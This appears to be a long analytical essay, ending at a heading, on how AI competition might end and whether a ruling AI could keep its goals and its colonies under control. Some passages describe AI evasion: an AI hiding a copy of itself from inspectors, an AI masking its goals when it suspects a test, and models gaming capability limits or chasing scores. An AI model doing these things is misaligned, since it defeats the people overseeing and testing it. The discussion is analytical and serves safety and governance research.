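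A commenter on the essay doubted that the cleverest agents would win, since ants are enormously successful without being clever. Small software agents could copy themselves using few resources and steal useful tricks from competitors, and a huge and varied population of them might beat a few brilliant AIs. One reply was that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. This argument is weaker for bacteria, which keep evolving resistance to our antibiotics. An agent that doubles every day multiplies about a thousandfold in ten days, so a slower but cleverer rival would have to stop it early.

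### A weaker link between intelligence and goals

The essay also cites Jessica Taylor's "obliqueness thesis", a position between Land's and the strong form of orthogonality. Taylor holds that an agent's mind doesn't divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which stay fixed. As an agent gets smarter, some of its values change, but different agents don't necessarily end up wanting the same thing.

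Beliefs and values are hard to separate. For example, one AI might think rain and sunshine are equally likely tomorrow, and value a paperclip twice as much if it rains. Another might think rain is twice as likely as sunshine, and value every paperclip equally. When choosing a plan, both give twice as much weight to paperclips made in the rain, so they always make the same choice, and nobody could tell from their choices which one had the unusual values.

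The evidence from humans fits Taylor's view better than either extreme. Evolution gave people drives that helped them survive and have children, and people now also build particle colliders and study abstract mathematics. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* takes this as evidence that intelligence transforms goals. Yet people still enjoy sweet food and sex, and a student who learns quantum mechanics rarely changes their taste in music. Losing faith in a god, however, can change what a person lives for. Only some discoveries seem to change people's goals, and brilliant people still want very different things.

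### Evidence that could settle the dispute

While they have rivals, an AI that loves intelligence and a patient paperclip-maker would both buy chips and do research, so most of what an AI does in that period doesn't help decide between these views. The views make different predictions about how goals change as AIs improve and what happens when competition ends.

| | Patient agents with any goal | Obliqueness | Selection for wanting intelligence |
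|---|---|---|---|
| Goals as AIs become more capable | Stay as they were | Change, but remain different | Converge on gaining intelligence |
| Growth among rivals | Much the same for every goal | Faster for some goals than others | Fastest for AIs that want intelligence |
| Behaviour once safe from rivals | Spend resources on the original goal | Spend them on a changed goal | Go on becoming more intelligent |

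Researchers could look for these differences in a closed simulation. They would train several AIs to pursue different goals, let each design its own successors, and make them compete for limited computing power. After many generations, they would remove the rivals and see how the survivors used the computing power they had won. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* lists similar results that would count against its thesis, such as self-modifying AIs that protect an arbitrary goal, or AIs with narrow goals that regularly beat AIs that pursue intelligence.

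The same simulation could measure how much of a disadvantage AIs face when they check that their successors stay loyal. If AIs that check fall behind by a steady percentage in each generation, checking is a lasting disadvantage. If the gap closes as they get better at checking, careful agents can keep their goals and still compete. Adding a population of simple, fast-copying agents would test the comparison with ants.

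AI models can't yet provide this evidence, because people choose their goals and decide how many copies to run. For a test to work, the surviving AIs would also have to believe that their rivals were gone. An AI that suspected a test might keep acting as if it had competitors, and an AI that was waiting to make paperclips would then look just like one whose only goal was more intelligence.

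## Ending competition by agreement, merger or strong defence

As long as rivals compete, selection can keep changing them. Victory by one rival would end this, and so might an agreement, a merger, or defences so strong that nobody has to keep up with the others. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper for the Center for the Governance of AI, Guive Assadi examines what happens if none of these comes about. He calls the result an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future could still turn out well. The term excludes compromises that leave every side a little dissatisfied and competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections.

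Assadi uses farming as a historical example. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies had more people and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, and over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer. Early farmers were less well nourished than hunter-gatherers and had more disease. Jared Diamond called the change humanity's worst mistake, but Assadi points out that nobody chose it, since a band that refused to farm could not have stopped its neighbours from farming.

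Competition seems weaker now. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and the restrictions probably make their economies less competitive. Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom from competitive pressure may not last. First, incomes can't keep rising forever on limited resources, and population growth could then bring them back down to subsistence. Second, technology has changed so fast that the institutions best suited to one period had no time to spread before the next began, but if progress slows, the best-suited institutions will have time to spread.

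He names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among independent powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. If competition would decide the future whenever all three were missing, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least:

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

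Someone who gives each of these conditions a 50% chance of holding has to accept a probability of at least 12.5% that competition will last. To get below 1%, they would need to be about 80% confident that each one will hold. The true probability could be higher than the product, because a world government might exist and do nothing about the competition.

### What a single defector could do

A world government can use force against a member that breaks its rules, but a power that never joins is harder to deal with. Assadi finds it much easier to imagine nearly every country joining than all of them. Even a poor outsider can be difficult to coerce. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but it has nuclear weapons and could shell Seoul.

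If an outsider with 1% of world output grew by 5% a year while everyone else agreed to grow by only 3%, its output would match the rest of the world's combined after about 240 years, leaving the others plenty of time to respond. If these were weekly growth rates, they would have less than five years.

Coordination without a government works best when cheating is easy to see and gains little. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered fishing spots and drew lots for them. Each day everyone moved to the next spot. A fisher who took someone else's spot would probably have met that fisher there, and could have gained at most a better catch for the day.

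A secret AI project might gain far more and be much harder to detect. One remedy, which Assadi takes from research on climate treaties, is for each party to deposit money in advance and lose it if it breaks the agreement. If successful cheating is worth G and the chance of detection is p, the deposit must exceed G(1 − p)/p to deter a cheater who would gain nothing if detected. That is a ninth of G if the chance of detection is 90%, and nine times G if it is 10%. If successful cheating would bring control of the world, nobody could deposit enough, and the cheater could seize the deposits anyway.

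A group of powers could restrain competition at home and leave outsiders alone, but Bostrom argued that selection would then act between powers, with those that cared only about economic output outgrowing those that protected other values. He concluded that only a singleton could control evolution. Assadi's second condition seems to contradict this, but the disagreement is partly about what counts as a singleton. Bostrom's definition covers a moral code that everyone follows and enforces, so an agreement strong enough to stop every defector might well qualify.

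Strong defence doesn't need everyone's consent. If territory is much harder to take than to hold, a defender can ignore a neighbour that arms itself or grows faster. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands were safe from farmers until farmers had ships that could reach them. Later technology could likewise end any defender's protection, although the distances between galaxies might give a more lasting advantage.

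Defence also protects only what the defender already holds. A faster neighbour can still claim everything that has no owner, so the defender's holdings stay secure but become a smaller share of the total. Assadi suggests that groups whose values would put them at a competitive disadvantage could, like the patient paperclip-maker, wait until they were safe before acting on those values.

### Why AIs might make binding agreements more easily

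Rational states can fail to make peace even when they agree about their chances in a war. In Assadi's example, both sides know that the stronger has a 60% chance of winning. Suppose a war would also destroy a tenth of all resources. Fighting then gives the two sides 54% and 36% on average, so both would prefer to divide everything 60–40. But if holding 60% raises the stronger side's chance of winning a later war to 80%, it can then demand 80%. The weaker side can foresee this, so it does better to fight now for 36% than to accept a peace that leaves it with 20%.

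The peace would hold if the stronger side could make a promise it could not break. An AI might do this by rewriting itself to always keep the agreement, then showing the other side its code as proof. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent AIs to coordinate so well that they behave like a single agent.

Assadi is not convinced, because if future systems resemble today's neural networks, their code may be no easier for them to read or rewrite than our brains are for us. AIs might redesign themselves to be more readable so they can make deals, but technology could also make deception easier.

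Readable code can still hide a deliberate flaw. In 2015 a contest asked programmers to write software for checking nuclear warheads under an imaginary disarmament treaty. The code had to look legitimate to expert judges but secretly approve fake warheads. The winning program changed how many bytes of data it analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material passed. A language that allowed mathematical proofs about the program might have exposed the trick, but the two sides could still have misunderstood what they had proved.

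Rivals could also jointly build autonomous robots to enforce an agreement. Assadi mentions this idea, called "treaty bots", which comes from Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each side would have to trust that the other had not sabotaged the design, the same difficulty as with the warhead software.

An AI that wants paperclips and one that wants staples could go further and merge fully, by building a successor, giving it all their resources and shutting themselves down. Neither would then be left to demand a larger share. Their agreement would have to specify how to divide the resources, such as 60% for paperclips and 40% for staples. If the successor instead valued each paperclip at 0.6 and each staple at 0.4, and both took the same resources to make, it would make only paperclips.

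### Bostrom's permanent alliances

Binding agreements could also form during a conflict. Bostrom suggested that weaker agents could win lasting safety by joining the winning side early. This depends on proof that nobody will change sides later, which he thought advanced agents might provide through mind-scanning and control over their own motives.

Coalitions would then compete for agents that had not yet joined. If two coalitions each held 45% of the resources, an agent with the remaining 10% could ask for generous terms. Once one coalition had 60%, another recruit would be worth much less to it. Weaker agents would therefore get the best terms by committing early, but those that joined the losing side would have no protection.

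The winning alliance could enforce laws on all its members, so Bostrom regarded it as a kind of singleton. He thought it better to create a singleton directly and avoid the losses and risk of the war.

A mind that repeatedly redesigns itself would find a permanent commitment especially hard to keep, because an upgrade might remove it. One possible remedy is Bostrom's "safety pacts", in which an agent gives others it trusts the power to undo any change to its mind that it would not have approved of beforehand. This works only if the trusted agents don't change in the same way.

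### Bargaining over shares and checking for hidden copies

Even if promises were unbreakable, the parties would still have to agree on shares. In the example of the two states, suppose the first puts its chance of winning at 70% and the second puts its own at 50%. They expect 63% and 45% from a war, which add up to 108%, so no division satisfies both. A deal is possible only if their estimated chances of winning add up to no more than about 111%.

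Sharing information would bring the estimates closer together, but some of it is dangerous to share. For example, the United States might find it hard to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike without revealing information that would help an enemy destroy them. Assadi hopes that zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving a claim without revealing anything else, could eventually help.

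Whether rivals settle also depends on their goals. People usually value extra wealth less as they get richer, which makes them more willing to settle. Someone whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their share would value a coin toss between getting everything and getting 1% the same as a guaranteed 10%. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would need a guaranteed 50.5% to give up the same coin toss. Assadi warns that this feature of human psychology may not last, so greater wealth won't necessarily make future agents more peaceful.

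An AI could also cheat by keeping a hidden copy of itself. It could let its rival inspect all its code, accept a merger and shut down, while a copy with the old goals remained in storage elsewhere. The inspection would not show whether other copies existed. But a stored copy cannot do anything until it runs, so inspectors could monitor chips and power supplies instead of searching for files. The copy would be most dangerous soon after the merger, when large amounts of hardware might still be outside the inspectors' reach.

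### The proposals of late 2026

Leading AI companies are now discussing how to restrain their own race. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Later that month OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better.

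On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but companies would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each one. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI had already paused work on its most capable models without knowing whether its rivals applied comparable standards. Common standards are meant to keep caution from putting a company at a disadvantage, but the proposal does not say who would enforce them.

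OpenAI suggests perplexity as a yardstick, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower score is better. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki's essay on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he objected to using perplexity alone as a limit, because it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

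IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models. Loss is another way to express perplexity, and the capability score comes from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index.

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

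A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure. He added that a limit might push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. He preferred to combine several safeguards, including tests of finished models, outside auditors based at the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor.

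Limits on computing power have a similar weakness. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that still works when companies relabel their research to avoid the limit. A definition that covered everything an AI company does would be hard to evade, but it would also restrict safety research. Later AIs would face the same problem with any agreement that limited some kinds of work and allowed others.

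Verification already conflicts with secrecy. The evaluation group METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Rival AIs might use a similar arrangement if they could find an inspector they both trusted to examine each side's secrets and share only its conclusions with the other.

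Even a pause is hard to confirm without an inspector. Anthropic said it had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. *Same Song, New Ticker*, on techtrenches.dev, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training starts.

A company or country that refuses to join an agreement to slow AI development might gain less than it seems. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy and might slow down too. Having less to copy would be a much weaker restraint on a future AI that could do all its own research.

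If the companies fail to agree, this will be only weak evidence that later AIs would fail too, since AIs might be able to rewrite their own motives or prove what they will do, which companies can't. Success would not be strong evidence that AIs could agree, because the American companies have a government that could enforce an agreement. For example, Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to build the next, and wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. AIs that no government could control would have to enforce such a rule themselves.

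## Competition inside a domain ruled by one AI

An AI that defeats or absorbs every rival on Earth would still have to run power stations, factories and laboratories, and it would probably need a huge number of subordinates to do so. Some would be copies of itself, each with a job. Others would be successors it has designed, narrow tools, or departments of copies that share a budget. There might also be people and firms under its rule. Any of these may compete with one another for resources.

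Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, say the picture of a single titanic mind is almost certainly wrong. They draw instead on major evolutionary transitions, such as when single cells combined into larger organisms. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, compared two results of such combining, organisms and states. An organism's cells carry out commands in their shared DNA, whereas rivalry in a state's markets and elections affects what the state does. Tomasik added that even an organism may contain some competition, for example between neurons to form connections.

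Copies of an AI can share exactly the same code and still have different aims. In Anthropic's trading experiments, Claude agents bargained against one another because they worked for different employees. If a ruling AI judges its transport department by deliveries made and its chip department by chips produced, the identical copies running them may compete for the same electricity.

### How one part could spread at the expense of the whole

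Suppose the AI has a hundred departments of equal size, and one of them exaggerates the value of its work. Each time the AI sets budgets, this department grows 2% more than the others, and it spends the money on copies of itself that also exaggerate. After about 230 rounds, it has half of all resources. If the AI sets budgets daily, that takes less than eight months. If exaggerators also do a fifth less useful work, the whole domain then produces 10% less than it could.

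The habit of exaggerating spreads because the department's new copies inherit it. The AI could prevent this by making every new copy from a stored original instead of from the department's current staff. The department might still get too much money, but its new copies would no longer inherit the habit. Bodies have similar safeguards. A liver cell normally divides only when chemical signals allow it, and the immune system destroys many cells that divide without them. These controls sometimes fail, which causes cancer.

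Outside rivals usually punish this kind of waste. A company whose departments pad their budgets loses customers to a leaner company, even if its managers never find out why. A ruling AI has no such rival, so it has to find the waste itself. Because the success of the whole seems assured, its departments also have more reason to care about their own share than about the whole. Roman emperors often had more to fear from a popular general than from an invasion, and guarding against him could weaken the army.

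The AI might still want some competition within its domain. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson points out that governments often use competition at smaller scales. Having two departments design rival reactors can reveal more than having one department design a reactor alone. Such competition is fairly safe as long as the winner can't use its prize to make unauthorised copies of itself.

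### Bostrom's case for controlling evolution

The AI has less control over people and firms, because it doesn't decide what they pass on. Bostrom cites a 1953 study that found that women among the Hutterites, a religious group that rejects birth control, had nine children on average. Suppose one person in 100,000 belonged to a group with that birth rate, all their children stayed in it, and everyone else had just enough children to replace themselves. The group would make up half the population after about eight generations. Hutterite families have since become much smaller, so parents did not pass the habit on faithfully. Uploads could copy their habits exactly, in far less time than a human generation.

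Bostrom was concerned for what he called eudaemonic agents, conscious beings who keep up interests such as art, play and friendship. If agents that gave up these interests grew faster, as in his "all work and no fun" scenario, the only ways to protect eudaemonic agents would be for a government to stop the faster-growing types from appearing or to change conditions so that they no longer grew faster.

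Bostrom thought that preventing new types from arising could only supplement other measures. Even with perfect copying, learning and new ideas would keep producing new types. To stop that, a government would have to ban personal experiments and social change, and he thought such a static society undesirable in itself. The ban would also come too late, because some people alive today would happily copy themselves and work without rest, and he saw no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population. Narrower bans could still help, such as a law against building powerful AIs that are hostile to human values.

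Bostrom therefore preferred the second approach. Banning the faster types would waste the work they do best, so he proposed to tax them and subsidise eudaemonic agents. Suppose the faster types grow by 12% a year and eudaemonic agents by 10%, and each group holds half of all resources. A yearly tax of 1% on the faster types' holdings, paid to the eudaemonic agents, makes both groups grow by 11%, so each keeps its half. If eudaemonic agents held only a tenth of all resources, a tax of 0.2% would preserve their share.

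Bostrom thought the task needed a singleton because a power that protected such agents would lose ground to one that did not. Suppose, using the same figures, that the taxed domain is one of two equal powers and the other consists entirely of the faster type. The taxed domain grows by 11% a year and its rival by 12%, so after about 510 years the taxed domain has 1% of the total. If it protected only a tenth of its resources, the same decline would take about 2,600 years. A power that foresaw its decline might abolish the subsidy long before its rival overtook it.

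An alternative is to let people who value eudaemonic lives pay for them. Besides the risk that stronger agents would seize their property, Bostrom gave two reasons why this might fail. First, some eudaemonic agents would change their minds or have children with different values, and their numbers would fall unless at least as many agents changed in the other direction. The second reason is the free-rider problem. A million people might all want such lives to exist in the distant future, but each could see that their own contribution would make almost no difference, so nobody would pay.

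A subsidy would reward any agent that could pass as eudaemonic, so inspectors would have to tell real examples from imitations. The ruler would also have to want to protect eudaemonic agents. An AI that wanted only paperclips could use the same taxes to discourage art and friendship.

### How an AI could keep its goals fixed

To steer everyone else in the same direction for long, the AI must also keep its own goals steady. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that this is technically feasible. The founders of a human institution die and leave texts that later officials have to interpret, but an institution run by AI could store the founding minds and consult them whenever the meaning of a rule was in doubt.

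Error-correcting codes would add spare data to the stored minds so that a computer could repair damaged parts. Copies at many sites would survive local disasters. Enforcers could also be copies with the same goals, spread widely enough that no small group could seize control. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could last until a worldwide catastrophe or an intelligent agent interrupted it.

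The simplest error-correcting code is a majority vote. Suppose the AI stores several copies of its goals, and each has a 1% chance of damage in any year. Once a year a computer compares the copies and replaces any that differ from the majority. With three copies, the vote can fail only if damage affects at least two in the same year. The chance of that is:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The second column of the table applies if each copy fails independently. The third adds a yearly chance of one in 10,000 that a single fault, such as a flaw in the software that compares the copies, damages them all.

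| Copies | Chance of failure per year, independent faults | Chance of failure per year with the shared fault added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 99 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 9,100 |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 1 in 10,000 |

With nine copies and only independent faults, the AI's goals have about a 99% chance of lasting a million years. Adding the shared fault reduces their average lifetime to about 10,000 years, and extra copies hardly help. The AI could make shared faults rarer by using different hardware and separately written software at each site, but an intelligent attacker would look for whatever the sites still had in common.

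### Copying errors and changes from learning

Voting can preserve a file, but an AI that runs a planet also has to learn. A copy that has managed the power grid for a year will differ from the stored original in many ways. Comparing the two reveals the differences, but not which are new knowledge and which are changes in goals. If the AI kept its goals in a separate part of its mind, it could lock that part and let the rest learn, but nobody knows how to separate goals from the rest of today's neural networks.

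The AI could use stored minds to avoid this problem. It could wake a fresh copy of the original, explain a new policy to it, ask whether it approves and shut it down before it changes much. Bostrom suggested a similar version of his safety pacts, in which an upload copies itself before the change and the copy serves as the trusted agent.

But the copy has to learn enough to judge the policy. An eighteenth-century judge would need years of study to rule on a dispute over mobile phone frequencies, and that study might change the judge's opinions on many other subjects. Whoever taught the judge could also slant the lessons.

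Alternatively, each version of the AI could check only the next one. Each version would understand its successor much better than the original would, but mistakes would accumulate. If each check had a 99.9% chance of preserving the AI's goals, the goals would have only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand redesigns. Having the original check every version avoids this problem, but the original has more to learn each time.

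Hanson doubts that immortal minds would keep their values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software can last indefinitely too, and it also changes. These examples are good evidence about systems in use, but they have little bearing on exact copying, since a stored program changes only if it is damaged or edited. The case for lock-in is therefore much stronger for stored minds than for the working copies that govern.

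Values can also drift when no type is outgrowing another. Tomasik thinks selection on human values is fairly weak today, with exceptions such as the Shakers, a religious group that forbade procreation. Human values have still changed considerably. Ideas also compete for people's attention, and those that suit human brains spread. Ideas might spread among AI copies in the same way. Because the copies think alike, an argument that changed one copy's goals might change them all, and a vote among the working copies would then approve the change.

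### Stagnation and the fall of empires

An AI could limit drift by forbidding experiments, but it might then achieve less. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson says that biospheres and industries with many competing firms tend to keep improving, while individual organisms, large programs, legal codes and empires tend to decay. Older firms also grow more slowly than younger ones. Hanson leaves open whether a world government would improve or decay, and asks whether keeping it simple and modular would be enough to prevent decay.

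Software is the most relevant of these examples, because a ruling AI would be software. Each change to a large program tends to make its parts more dependent on one another, which makes the next change harder. Engineers can tidy the program for a while, but they almost always end up rewriting it from scratch. A complete rewrite would be the riskiest kind of redesign for a ruling AI, because the AI would have to carry every goal over into an unfamiliar structure.

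Stagnation alone would not end the AI's rule if nobody else could challenge it. In a 2026 online discussion, a critic of the orthogonality thesis argued that a stagnant ruler would eventually break up. The critic used the word "Lonelyton" for a single top-level agency that effectively controls its domain but need not be eternal or perfectly stable. Rome, the Aztec Empire and the British Empire were Lonelytons within smaller worlds. Britain's empire was inventive at its height and helped to produce the Industrial Revolution, but later stagnated and dissolved, and its parts went on competing. On this view, a Lonelyton must keep becoming more intelligent or selection will resume among its parts.

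These empires all had outside rivals, however. Spaniards and their local allies overthrew the Aztecs, and two world wars against other great powers drained Britain's wealth. We can't learn from their histories how long either empire would have lasted without rivals.

*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* comes closer to separating the two causes, using a computer model of Old World states. In the model, 30% of states collapse from within and growing neighbours annex the rest. Larger states have fewer neighbours that can invade them, and all of the largest empires collapse from within. These collapses follow from the model's assumption that in every agrarian state, the elite runs out of opportunities as the population grows, which leads to a crisis. A state that starts with few people lasts about 500 years, while its successors start with more and last only about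 200. Because the model assumes this cause of collapse, the result supports the Lonelyton argument less than it appears to.

A ruling AI could avoid that crisis by creating only as many ambitious subordinates as it had posts for. But if it enforced only a few background rules and let uploads or firms multiply freely, it might face a very similar one.

The evidence from real states is more mixed. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer et al., 2023) applied the statistics of human ageing to premodern societies. A state's risk of ending rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off, whereas a human's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years. Some states lasted for millennia. According to Washington State University's summary of the study, the pattern was similar in Europe, the Americas and China, although Chinese dynasties had an upper limit of around 300 years.

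A risk that levels off can still be far too high for lock-in. A state with a steady 0.5% risk of ending each year has less than a 1% chance of lasting 1,000 years. An even chance of lasting a million years requires a yearly risk of about one in 1.4 million. No empire has come close, but empires couldn't store their founders or make exact copies of loyal officials. Their history is a reason to expect succession disputes and disloyal generals, both of which an AI might be able to prevent. The history of empires is weaker evidence about software decay or changes from learning, which could affect an AI even if its subordinates were loyal.

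Hanson later suggested in *Beware Competent World Govt* that a world government might avoid decay by using futarchy, his proposal for people to choose goals and for betting markets to pick the policies most likely to achieve them. He thinks this might prevent civilisation from collapsing if the chosen goals were incompatible with collapse. But he admits that he had missed the most worrying scenario, a world government that is competent and has bad values.

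A ruling AI could also try to get new ideas without giving up control. It might set up thousands of research groups with different methods, let them compete for a few years, then take their best ideas and close them down. It would have to adopt their discoveries without adopting any new goals that came with them, which is the same difficulty it faces when its own copies learn. With more time, the groups would probably discover more, but their goals would also have longer to change.

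## Keeping control across interstellar distances

A ruling AI on Earth could close down a research group within seconds of noticing that the group's goals had changed. It could not do this to a colony around another star, because nothing known travels faster than light. Light takes about eight hours to cross the orbit of Neptune, more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, and about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. A colony at one edge of the galaxy would wait about 200,000 years for a reply from the opposite edge.

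Even nearby colonies would be largely on their own. In Nautilus, the philosopher Torres gives the example of Gliese 581, a star about 20 light years away. A ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80 years to get there, and Earth would learn of its arrival about a century after launch. An AI that thought a thousand times as fast as a person would experience a 20-year wait for a message as 20,000 years. It could slow itself down while it waited, but then it would react slowly in an emergency.

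A colony therefore has to act without instructions. Its mind may start as an exact copy of the ruler's, and identical copies with the same information would make the same decision without communicating. But the copies soon learn different things. Even perfectly loyal colonies could end up following different laws. If the ruler revised its laws every thousand years, a colony 50,000 light years away would always be 50 versions behind.

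Corrections may also arrive too late. If the ruler discovers a fault in a probe ten years after launch and radios a correction, the message takes another ten years to catch a probe moving at half the speed of light, but 990 years to catch one moving at 99% of that speed.

### The arithmetic of defection

Suppose there are N colonies, and each has an independent chance p of breaking away at some point in its history. The chance that all of them stay loyal is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one breakaway is:

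1 − (1 − p)^N

| Colonies | Chance of a breakaway if p is one in a million | Largest p that keeps the chance below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 million | 63% | About 1 in 100 million |
| 100 billion | Practically certain | About 1 in 10 trillion |

The last row corresponds to roughly one colony for every star in the Milky Way. To keep the risk below 1% over a million years, the ruler would need each colony's annual chance of breaking away to be no more than about one in ten quintillion (10^19).

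The formula assumes that colonies break away independently, which is unlikely if they all run copies of the same AI. Suppose p is one in a million and there are 100 billion colonies. If breakaways are independent, about 100,000 colonies leave. If the copies are so alike that they all stay or all leave, the ruler has a one in a million chance of losing every colony and otherwise loses none. The average loss is the same in both cases, but making colonies alike protects the ruler from small rebellions while exposing it to a total one.

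Colonies could also inherit disloyalty. If each colony founds two more, settling 100 billion stars takes about 36 generations, and a fault in either of the first colony's two offspring could spread to half the galaxy. At a fault rate of one in a million, about 100,000 colonies would be outside the ruler's control if disloyalty were not inherited. If breakaway colonies keep founding new ones at the normal rate and all their descendants are disloyal, the number rises to about 3.5 million, which is still only one colony in 28,000.

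### Whether one breakaway colony would matter

If every star already had an owner and owners could easily defend what they held, a single rebel would have one star out of 100 billion. The ruler would no longer control everything, but its loss would be negligible.

A rebel colony matters much more if there are still empty stars to settle. Suppose a colony breaks away when there are a hundred colonies, and both sides then double their numbers at steady rates. To end up with half the galaxy, the rebel has to double about 23% faster than the loyal colonies. If it breaks away when there are already a billion colonies, it has to double more than six times as fast. A late rebel's chances are even worse than this suggests, because loyal colonies would probably surround it. The ruler therefore needs its most reliable controls at the start of settlement.

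A rebel that could not expand might still do great harm if it had a weapon that worked across the galaxy.

### Bostrom's law-carrying probes

Bostrom proposes that a singleton could keep control over cosmic distances by giving every probe a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws. One law would require each colony to ensure that its offspring had the same desire. Another would require stricter checks as technology improved, so that the probability of defection fell towards zero.

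How fast the chance of defection has to fall depends on how fast the number of colonies grows. Suppose the number doubles each generation and the first colony has a one in 10,000 chance of defecting. If the checks never improve, about 10 million of the 100 billion colonies defect. If the chance halves with every generation, this offsets the growth in numbers, and the risk that any colony defects stays below 0.4%. By the last generation, however, each colony's chance of defecting has to be less than one in 100 trillion.

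Error-correcting codes could make copying errors that rare. But they don't help if the original design has a flaw that the checks don't detect, or if a loyal colony changes its mind after ten thousand years of learning. A colony that wants to obey the law could also misunderstand it. A short list of prohibitions would be harder to misunderstand than a full legal code. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested a constitution for all settlements that would forbid hostile acts, preparing advanced weapons for use against one another, and seizing new territory in inappropriate ways.

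Colonies could enforce such a law themselves, without a capital. A loyal colony five light years from a rebel could see the rebel's actions five years after they happened and respond without asking permission. The colonies could then still count as a singleton under Bostrom's broad definition. But colonies would sometimes misjudge their neighbours. One might mistake a harmless experiment for a rebellion and attack before anyone could correct the mistake.

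Bostrom adds that a singleton could postpone large-scale settlement until it had the technology to keep itself stable. An AI with no rivals that might settle the stars first would lose little by waiting a few thousand years, because many stars will shine for billions of years.

### Central control or expansion

In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests that a world government might prefer never to expand. He expects a strong world government within a few centuries, because human organisations have kept growing and most people want more regulation of shared problems. Such a government might limit population growth, economic competition and changes in values. An independent colony could abandon all these limits and eventually outcompete the industries back home. The colony would also lower the status of whoever ran the central government.

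Hanson thinks the government would find it very hard to keep its colonies under tight control. Distant colonists couldn't take part in government as equals without greatly slowing every decision. A single colony that broke away and kept expanding could undo the government's success with all the others. He therefore expects the authorities to be strongly tempted to ban settlement beyond some manageable distance. The great political conflict of the future would then be between these authorities and rebels trying to slip past them.

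Hanson's argument is strongest for a government whose members have different values and want a say in decisions. An AI could send out copies that already agree with it and don't mind having no say, though they might later change.

Posting loyal troops to each colony would only shift the problem to keeping the troops loyal. A reader of Overcoming Bias asked why a garrison 25 light years away would keep obeying a government that needed generations to replace or resupply it. Another pointed out that thousands of people a year escape even from North Korea, and that a permanent ban on settlement would have to prevent every escape.

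A ban would still be much easier to enforce than a law for the whole galaxy, because the government would only have to watch one planetary system, where signals take hours. It might also be able to catch an escaped ship with a faster one. But if one ship a year had a one in 10,000 chance of getting away for good, the ban would probably fail within 7,000 years.

States have given up expansion before. Ming China sent enormous fleets as far as East Africa in the fifteenth century, then stopped and moved many communities away from the coast. But smugglers evaded its restrictions on private sea trade, and the government relaxed them in 1567.

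Settlement might also stop without a ban. Another of Hanson's readers noted that a colony too far away to send much back is a poor investment for its founders. If each colony founded fewer than one new colony on average, expansion would eventually die out. But a few colonies that valued expansion for its own sake could keep it going, and their descendants would make up a growing share of the settled stars.

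### Who would control the first launches

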